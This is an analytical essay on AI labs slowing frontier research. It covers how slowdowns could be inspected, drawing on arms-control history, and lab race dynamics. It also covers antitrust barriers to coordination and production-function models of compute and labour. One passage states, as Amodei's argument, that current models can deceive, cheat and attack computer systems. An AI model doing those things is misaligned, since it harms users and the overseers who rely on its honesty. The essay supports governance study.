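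Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' confidential information at risk.

### When proof gives too much away

That objection is an example of a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection has to show that a state is complying without giving the inspecting side a serious advantage, and that sometimes no level of inspection can do both.

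Their model has one side that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first side will keep to a deal if cheating would cost it at least as much as it would gain. Leaving out a discount for future benefits, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the deal can offer for complying. G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

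Suppose that S is 40, G is 100 and k is 5. To deter a secret effort with a 30% chance of success, the monitor needs at least a 46% chance of noticing it. If the chance of success rises to 40%, the monitor needs at least a 79% chance. Automated research could raise the chance of success by letting a lab turn a few secret weeks into a decisive lead, so such a lab would need much closer watching. Because a 46% chance of detection is enough in the first case, inspection can deter cheating without being certain to catch it.

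Security concerns limit how much an inspection can reveal. The inspected side will refuse an inspection if the monitor would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if an inspection can reveal enough to deter cheating and still be safe enough to accept.

Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To prove the suspension, it would have had to let inspectors examine Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that guarded him, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

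A lab that really had slowed down could find itself in the same position, though with much lower stakes. The records that would prove its slowdown are also some of its most valuable secrets. To confirm that a large job is safety research, an inspector may need to read the code, see the dataset and learn what the team hopes to find. A rival that learned a better training method from an inspection could use it in its next model, and the inspection would then have sped up the research it was meant to help slow down. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence show that labs take this risk seriously even with an evaluator they chose themselves.

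How much inspectors need to see depends on the limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which happens in a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, which could happen at any number of military bases. Inspectors can check the production ban more easily without learning other secrets. A complete stop at a data centre would have the same advantage, because inspectors could confirm that the chips were idle without reading any code. To check a cap on capabilities research, they would have to sort through the lab's projects to see which ones counted. So the milder limit, which a lab would find easier to accept, could require more intrusive inspection.

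Arms control negotiators have sometimes found ways to inspect without exposing secrets. In the first round of INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The later version limited the most intrusive monitoring to one plant on each side and relied on a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. An inspector at an AI lab might similarly use a program that reads all of the lab's code but reports only possible violations. Both the lab and the inspector would have to trust that program, which is much harder to test than a device for measuring missiles.

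A neutral body could also carry out the inspections. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA report that found no state had made a substantiated complaint about a leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a neutral body works only if each side believes the other hasn't infiltrated it, and the inspections in Iraq didn't meet that condition. Training secrets may be particularly hard to protect, because a valuable one can be short enough for an inspector to remember.

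### What makes a research limit checkable

Inspectors mostly verify arms control treaties by counting objects, whereas a slowdown limits an activity. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that nobody was doing research they had banned, but leaves open exactly which research that would be. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

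Scher thinks that how easily governments can check a ban depends heavily on how much compute the research needs. A 2025 analysis he cites found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so to learn whether an idea will improve a frontier model, a lab has to test it on far more chips, which are easier to detect.

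People are another constraint. Perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for inspectors to concentrate on them. Scher also guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Automation makes both points less reassuring. Anyone can copy an automated researcher, and a copy won't defect to another country or be deterred by prison. But monitoring everything an AI system does raises fewer objections than monitoring a person.

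Scher lists 28 mechanisms, which he groups by what they target:

| Target | Mechanisms | Scher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; orders from national leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | Whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are straightforward; lie detection needs research |
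| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring of work computers; checks on chip-design software; checks on chip factories; signed statements of compliance; registration of research plans; review before publication; training for researchers; records on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secure workplaces | Signed statements are straightforward; for AI code review, inspectors must know that it covers everything and that nobody can fool it |
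| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; of what models write; of training data; of chip activity in general; limits on which models may run | Most in need of further research |
| Spread of dangerous technology (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; protecting existing algorithms and data | Helpful, but not verification in the usual sense |

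Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best at declared labs. He would also have inspectors review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A team that found a better algorithm on a small hidden cluster would then have trouble using it on the big clusters that inspectors watch.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do most research, because a hidden project would then no longer need experts, only chips. He is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

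His paper is about banned research. A slowdown that still allowed some research would be harder to check, because inspectors who found an unreported experiment would have to work out whether it took the lab over its limit.

### Harder to hide than it looks?

Anthropic makes the strongest objection to this approach when it calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". It distinguishes detecting a violation from the higher standard of verifying compliance, and thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. It also points out that earlier regimes took decades to build the infrastructure and trust they needed, and adds, "We don't have that long."

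Mobile missiles may be a better comparison than silos. Satellites could count missiles in silos, so the earlier treaties that covered them needed no inspectors. But satellites could lose track of the INF missiles, whose mobile launchers could move at night. The negotiators dealt with this partly by having inspectors watch a factory gate that such missiles had to pass through. Chips could be tracked in a similar way, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors who knew where new chips went would have less need to find each training run, though they would still have to find the chips that labs already own.

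Scher's distinction between small experiments and large tests is also a partial reply. A lab could almost certainly hide eight chips, but would have much more trouble hiding the hundreds of thousands it might want for a frontier training run. So inspection might work well for large runs but badly for the search for better methods. A cheat would then have a growing stock of untested ideas, a much smaller advantage than a finished model. That advantage would grow if AI systems learned to predict from small experiments which ideas would work at scale.

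The inspections started quickly, although Anthropic is right that trust took decades. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk on 2 July 1988, less than seven months later. However, both governments already had satellites in orbit and had spent years in earlier negotiations.

Because time is short, Baker proposes starting with a weak inspection system that governments can strengthen later. The IAEA's first safeguards covered little more than research reactors, and it gained its strongest powers only after the failure in Iraq. He thinks inspecting large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear inspection if people first develop secure ways to check chips without exposing what they are working on, and set up an early inspection system with room to expand. His optimism applies only to training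 that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and he was writing in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research.

### What one lab could invite on its own

A lab can accept inspections without waiting for a treaty. The states that already had nuclear weapons didn't have to accept IAEA inspections, but they volunteered their commercial nuclear plants. According to Baker, this reportedly did much to ease other countries' fears that inspection would put their industries at a disadvantage. A lab that let inspectors in first could try to reassure its rivals in the same way.

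A lab could volunteer for 10 of Scher's 12 mechanisms for declared organisations. The other two mainly concern chip designers and factories. The lab could register its research plans, keep records for inspectors and let an outside program review its code. It could also have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. Scher notes that such statements are cheap but would not stop a highly competent cheat. Their main use would probably be to make staff ask questions before signing.

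A lab that had promised to slow down could also deposit a large sum with a trustee, who would pay it to any employee who proved that the lab had broken its promise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already rewards whistleblowers, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The lab's reward would uncover undeclared compute better than most forms of inspection, because hidden clusters need people to build and run them.

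A lab can invite inspectors to the sites it declares, but it cannot issue an international search warrant or authorise a foreign intelligence agency to look for its secret data centres. Inspection by invitation therefore leaves the same gap that Iraq exploited, and governments would have to provide the powers to find undeclared sites.

The lab could at least make its invitation to inspectors harder to withdraw. New START required either side to give three months' notice before leaving, and the lab could accept a similar notice period in its contract with the inspectors. It could still lock them out before the period ended, as Russia did, but its rivals would then know to stop relying on the slowdown.

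## The case against slowing alone

A lab could invite inspectors, prove that it had slowed down, and still lose its lead to a rival that kept going. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if safety fell behind. Jared Kaplan said the company felt that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for other labs to do the same.

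### Handing the lead to rivals

Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Each lab gains by racing whether or not the other slows down, so both race, even if both would prefer that everyone slowed. Martin adds that investors also push labs to race, citing the fall in AI stocks in the days after Amodei first called for a slowdown. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao had already concluded in July that labs must coordinate to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

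Google's actions in the autumn lend this argument some support. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on 12 September. In late October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among the models it tests, and Google announced a new robotics model in November. Google must have begun work on these models well before OpenAI's eleven-day stop in September, so the stop did not give it the lead. But a rival can clearly endorse pacing without changing what it releases.

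The other rivals are in China. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that US labs are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's delay slowed its research by the full six weeks, it would use up 12–23% of that lead. If Lifland is right that it holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, it would use up less than 2%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter chip controls.

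Kaplan's remark can be reconciled with the November delay, because he was talking about stopping, whereas Anthropic has postponed one run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives some rough figures. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops, it gives up any chance of securing that 20-point advantage. But if a delay would raise Anthropic's figure to 85%, the advantage grows to 25 points, and the delay is worthwhile as long as Anthropic loses less than a fifth of its chance of finishing first.

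Security strengthens the case for a short delay. Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its next model's weights, and a rival that stole them could catch up at once. If the lead over Chinese labs is nine months and a theft would erase all of it, a delay that shortened the lead by the full six weeks would have to make theft about 15 percentage points less likely to be worthwhile. If the delay shortened the lead by only three days, a reduction of one point would be enough.

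Amodei also hopes that other labs will copy Anthropic, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic when it announced its own resident evaluators about two months after Anthropic promised to admit them. But evaluators take up little of a lab's research time, and a lab has much less reason to copy a rival's delay.

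Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, there may be little difference between the 80% and the 60%, and Anthropic has a much weaker reason to keep competing.

### Restraint that suits the company

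David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses talk of safety to win rules that slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. Nolan points out that the company called for a global pause in June, a week after it filed confidentially for its stock market listing. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says of Amodei, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead."

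EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an essay from The Conversation, suggests several reasons a slowdown could suit the leading labs. They have spent enormous amounts on their existing models and need to earn that money back. Good training data is getting scarcer, and data centres are hard to build. If progress levelled off for these reasons, the labs could conveniently explain it as a safety pause.

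A plateau is a poor explanation for the pauses of 2026, because METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace. It is more plausible that a lab might lack the chips for one particular run, or might not have finished preparing for it, and then describe the wait as caution. The lab's internal records could help to separate the two:

| Evidence | If the lab chose to wait | If it would have waited anyway |
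|---|---|---|
| Schedule from before the decision | A firm start date in November | No firm date, or one that had already slipped |
| Chips | The lab had reserved them and then gave them other work | They had not arrived, or other jobs still needed them |
| Data and training code | Ready by November | Large changes continued through December |
| Internal debate | Someone argued for starting on time | Nobody proposed starting in November |
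| Restart | Follows the end of the security work | Follows the arrival of chips or data |

A delay may be partly chosen and partly forced. Suppose a lab planned to start on 24 November, had its chips and data ready on 8 December, and started on 5 January. It could accurately report a six-week delay, but it chose only four of those weeks, because it could not have started in the first two. It would be more honest for the lab to count from the first day it could have started.

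The schedule is the weakest of these records, because a lab that expected praise for a delay could set an early date it never meant to keep. Chips that the lab had paid for and set aside are better evidence. Anthropic's staff transfers are too, because a lab that was only waiting for chips would have little reason to move so many people out of the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan, but that doesn't settle the matter. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company very little. They may also have feared worse news, since rumours about an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated all weekend.

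A separate charge is that safety rules protect the leaders, which could be true even if every delay were real. The Conversation's essay argues that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller companies, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The charge fits export controls, which Amodei openly supports as a way to keep the lead. It fits his waiting period less well, because that rule covers models with significantly greater capabilities and so would mostly restrict whoever was ahead. It partly fits testing and auditing, since a small lab would have to spend a larger share of its budget on them.

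A delay can serve a company's interests and still slow its research. The motive matters mainly for predicting whether the company would delay again if doing so hurt its business.

### Six weeks is too little

Other critics think Anthropic has given up far too little. Nolan reports that, days before the company's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

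As an alternative, Lifland and his colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the chance of disaster. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. Like Kaplan in February, he doesn't expect one lab to gain enough time by stopping alone.

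Amodei argues that time is more useful now than in 2023, when researchers first called for a pause. He compares studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study those faults directly. This is a good reason to expect better safety research from a year of delay now than in 2023, but it doesn't show that one or two years would be enough.

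Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they can't. To rely on that promise, people who already believe they can't would have to trust the judgement of the company they are worried about.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objects more to how labs decide on pauses than to how long the pauses last. After the summer pauses, he told Fortune that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies should use the time to build preventative controls. A 14-day wait after every frontier model comes closer to such pacing than a single six-week delay, because others can anticipate it.

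### What a delay costs everyone else

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if he is right, slowing down would mean that some people die who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of these deaths, a year's delay would result in about 20 million preventable deaths.

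The usual reply is that a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could save as many lives. There are about eight billion people, so lowering the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by a quarter of a percentage point would save 20 million lives on average. The argument depends on whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by at least that much, which nobody has measured. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says he would accept growth of 9% a year instead of 10% as insurance against the risks. Over a decade, that would leave the economy about a year behind.

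The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns in a report on pacing that nobody should decide lightly to slow AI, because more advanced AI could bring faster growth, new technologies and cures. But it considers the risks of automated research serious enough to justify preparing now. It also worries that if serious harm occurs while the government is unprepared, frightened politicians will resort to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

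IFP proposes a slowdown only if a lab's automated research crosses a set threshold. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set the thresholds. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. People who doubt that AI can greatly accelerate its own development could accept this rule, because if they are right it would rarely apply. IFP adds that AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today.

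IFP's other concern is the regulator. It proposes five criteria for action in the near term:

- It should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never appear.
- It should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
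- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would therefore improve the government's knowledge and tools without giving it the power to stop research. They include a data centre that outsiders could fully verify and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. Amodei would go further and let the government block dangerous models through a well-defined administrative process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This may not reassure people who fear misuse, since an agency with bad motives could still follow the process.

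Lost benefits and distrust of regulators are weak objections to a lab slowing alone. No regulator is involved, and if the lab's rivals continue, the public may get most of the benefits at nearly the same time. The lost benefits become large only if every lab slows, but then no rival gains the lead. Critics therefore can't make both the lost-benefits objection and the race argument at full strength against the same slowdown.

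### Why the labs can't simply agree

An agreement between rivals would solve the prisoner's dilemma, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from deciding on its own to improve its products more slowly, but if the leading labs agreed to do so, a court might treat the agreement as a conspiracy to withhold a better product.

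Safety concerns may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. A limit on how quickly the labs' models improve is also a limit on quality, which would weaken any claim the labs could make that they still compete on price and quality and share only a safety standard.

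Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of other paying customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They also cite the July statement by lab employees about the pressure not to slow down alone.

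The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. But they oppose an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Under US law, it isn't enough to show that competitors acted alike or praised one another's ideas in public. The labs' later conduct looks more like separate decisions, since they stopped different things at different times and for different reasons. But OpenAI said in September that it was working on safety with its two main competitors, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers will want to know what those companies discussed. If the plaintiffs win, they are entitled to three times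 their losses, though it would be hard to calculate how much a subscriber loses when a better model arrives late.

Amodei had foreseen the problem. In his September essay he asked the government to mediate talks between labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The request has met a hostile reception in Washington:

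- The Trump administration called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption they sought as broad.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).
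- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and suggests other ways to structure safety talks.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked antitrust experts in November whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation, so the labs need no exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks labs already have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would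 sue. That could work well for shared tests or incident reports, but the department would be much less likely to clear a joint limit on progress, especially under an administration that wants American labs to go faster.

Labs have little official guidance on cooperating with each other. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market research group, notes that regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the previous administration without replacing them. Regulators were working on new guidelines in July, and CEI has asked that these cover AI safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of an antitrust case could deter labs from cooperating even when the benefits were clear.

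The uncertainty also affects Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same. To rely on one another's pauses, the labs would need to know when each run would start and how much computing power it would use. Antitrust lawyers usually tell competitors not to exchange plans like these. Resident evaluators could reduce the problem if they confirmed that a lab had kept its public promise but did not share its plans. A court could still object to promises that the labs had arranged together.

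Congress could spare the labs this legal risk by imposing a limit itself, because labs that obey a law have not made an agreement. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become, according to Lotz. If the labs adopted such limits among themselves, they would still face the legal risk. A law would need President Trump's signature, and he rejected calls for regulation in September.

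## Does limiting one input slow the research?

A law that limited compute at every American lab would remove the antitrust risk and the labs' fear of falling behind each other. It would slow research only if the labs couldn't make up for the missing chips. Dean and Larsen point out that any real slowdown has to reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make a lab use its inputs less efficiently. But a lab with fewer chips and many more AI researchers might choose its experiments so well that having fewer chips barely slowed it.

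### Trading chips for labour

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research, known as the function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, and L is labour, both human and AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a lab that wants the cheapest mix raises its ratio of chips to researchers by about σ%. When σ is below 1, compute and labour are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. (At exactly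 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and count equally, so γ is 0.5 and F is 1. The lab then cuts its research compute to a third. With a low elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1:

F = 1 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.50

With a high elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½:

F = (0.5 × √⅓ + 0.5 × 1)² = 0.62

The lab loses 50% of its research effort in the first case and 38% in the second, which is not a huge difference. The gap grows as labour becomes more abundant. Here each loss compares the capped lab with an uncapped one that has the same labour:

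| Labour | Loss if σ = 0.5 | Loss if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 38% |
| 10 times as much | 65% | 19% |
| 100 times as much | 66% | 8% |

At the low elasticity, the capped lab could not exceed two-thirds of its original effort, however much labour it added. At the high elasticity, ten times the labour would raise its effort to 3.5 times the original. The elasticity therefore matters much more for a lab that relies mainly on agents than for one that relies mainly on people.

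However, the cap that Dean and Larsen propose also covers the compute that runs agents. Suppose that agents do almost all the research, and the lab already has ten times its original labour. It could cut the compute for experiments to a third, or the labour, or both:

| What the lab cuts to a third | Loss if σ = 0.5 | Loss if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 65% | 19% |
| Labour only | 15% | 54% |
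| Both | 67% | 67% |

The last row is the same for any elasticity, because in this function cutting both inputs to a third always cuts output to a third. The effect of a cap on agents as well as experiments therefore depends much less on the disputed value of σ than the effect of a cap on only training and experiments. Output would fall by less than the row shows, because the cap doesn't reduce the number of human staff.

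A waiting period makes the lab do its research with slightly weaker models, which reduces labour far less than a cut to a third would. A wait would work best in the cases where a limit on experiments works worst, so uncertainty about the elasticity is another reason to combine it with a compute cap, as elifland and romeo would ideally do.

### What four labs' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more the labs shifted from people to chips in response, the higher σ must be. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

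Whitfill and Wu's second version measures experiments instead of raw compute, because as frontier models grow, a lab needs larger experiments to learn what will work on the next one. They divided a lab's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab also runs more large experiments.

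The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both, the labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper relative to staff, this suggests that the labs were replacing staff with compute. But if each useful experiment was getting more expensive, the labs were paying more for something they couldn't replace with staff.

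Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate can't show how labs responded when that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it "could be badly wrong".

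The first estimate is fragile as well. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, just below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. With only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included 1. The headcounts also mix researchers with operations and product staff, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the labs' research before 2025. The study describes well what someone would need to measure, but a regulator can't use it to work out how much a cap would slow research in 2027.

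How much a compute cap would slow research depends largely on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a training method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient, but a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A lab limited to small runs might reject that method. If many improvements are like this, a compute cap would slow research a lot.

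Davidson agrees that methods that work only in larger runs make it harder for AI to accelerate its own progress without more compute, but he thinks the effect is small. A lab's runs grow enormously over several years, so part of the progress measured over that period comes from such methods. He guesses that labs measure their progress every few months, when run sizes have hardly changed, so these methods would account for little of the gain. He wants labs to publish the data that would settle the question.

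### Research that has to happen in order

Whitfill and Wu also describe how research effort turns into better algorithms:

improvement per unit of time = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms so far, θ is a constant, and φ reflects whether further improvements get easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work at once. Cutting effort to a third slows progress to a third of its previous pace if λ is 1, but only to 58% if λ is 0.5.

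Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which implies that speed scales with compute to the power of about 0.7. In Dean and Larsen's example, a cap cuts a lab's research compute from 66% of its chips to 20%, a reduction of about 70%. If that scaling holds, the lab's research would slow by about 57%.

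A fixed exponent still implies that a lab could go as fast as it liked if it had enough researchers and chips. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. However many engineers a robot factory had, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. AI experiments also take time because some calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but they don't make each one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work.

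Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. Automation could reverse this by multiplying the researchers. The effect would then depend on how quickly labs get better at working in parallel. If they improve as quickly as their research inputs grow, progress could accelerate as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration would be slower, or research might settle at a faster but steady rate. Nobody has measured this well. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training nanoGPT more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

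These limits make a compute cap less effective. A lab that already has more agents than it can coordinate could drop its most repetitive work first and lose very little. A limit on time would be harder to get around. If a lab stops all its experiments for two weeks, every chain of experiments that depend on one another finishes two weeks later, however many chips the lab owns.

A thought experiment points in a different direction. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary labs that use the same total compute, ten million H100-years:

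| | Slow lab | Normal lab | Automated lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Like today's frontier labs after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated lab's 50 years represent one calendar year with AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that the normal lab would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what the slow lab achieves in its week. He argues that if having fewer, slower staff would hurt that much, having more, faster staff should help about as much. His best guess is that the automated lab would make progress about 20 times as fast as the normal one, without more compute.

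If that is right, a fixed limit on experiments would not prevent research from speeding up greatly. But the automated lab has 2,500 times as many researcher-years as the normal lab, so a twentyfold gain would mean steeply diminishing returns to labour.

The comparison may not be symmetrical, however, because the slow lab has far more chips than its staff could use well, while the automated lab might run out of chips long before it ran out of good ideas. Greenblatt doubts that today's balance of compute and labour happens to be the point where extra labour stops helping, since research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. One reply is that frontier models grew too, so labs could not necessarily run more near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this same point, and the thought experiment can't resolve it.

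### The same model for fewer operations

Another weakness of a cap fixed in operations is that labs keep finding ways to do more with each operation. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (BackslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Kaplan says that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms.

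The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on that post, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. He guesses that the run Anthropic has delayed until January would use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the gain at about 3.5-fold. Either rate quickly reduces the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 operations now:

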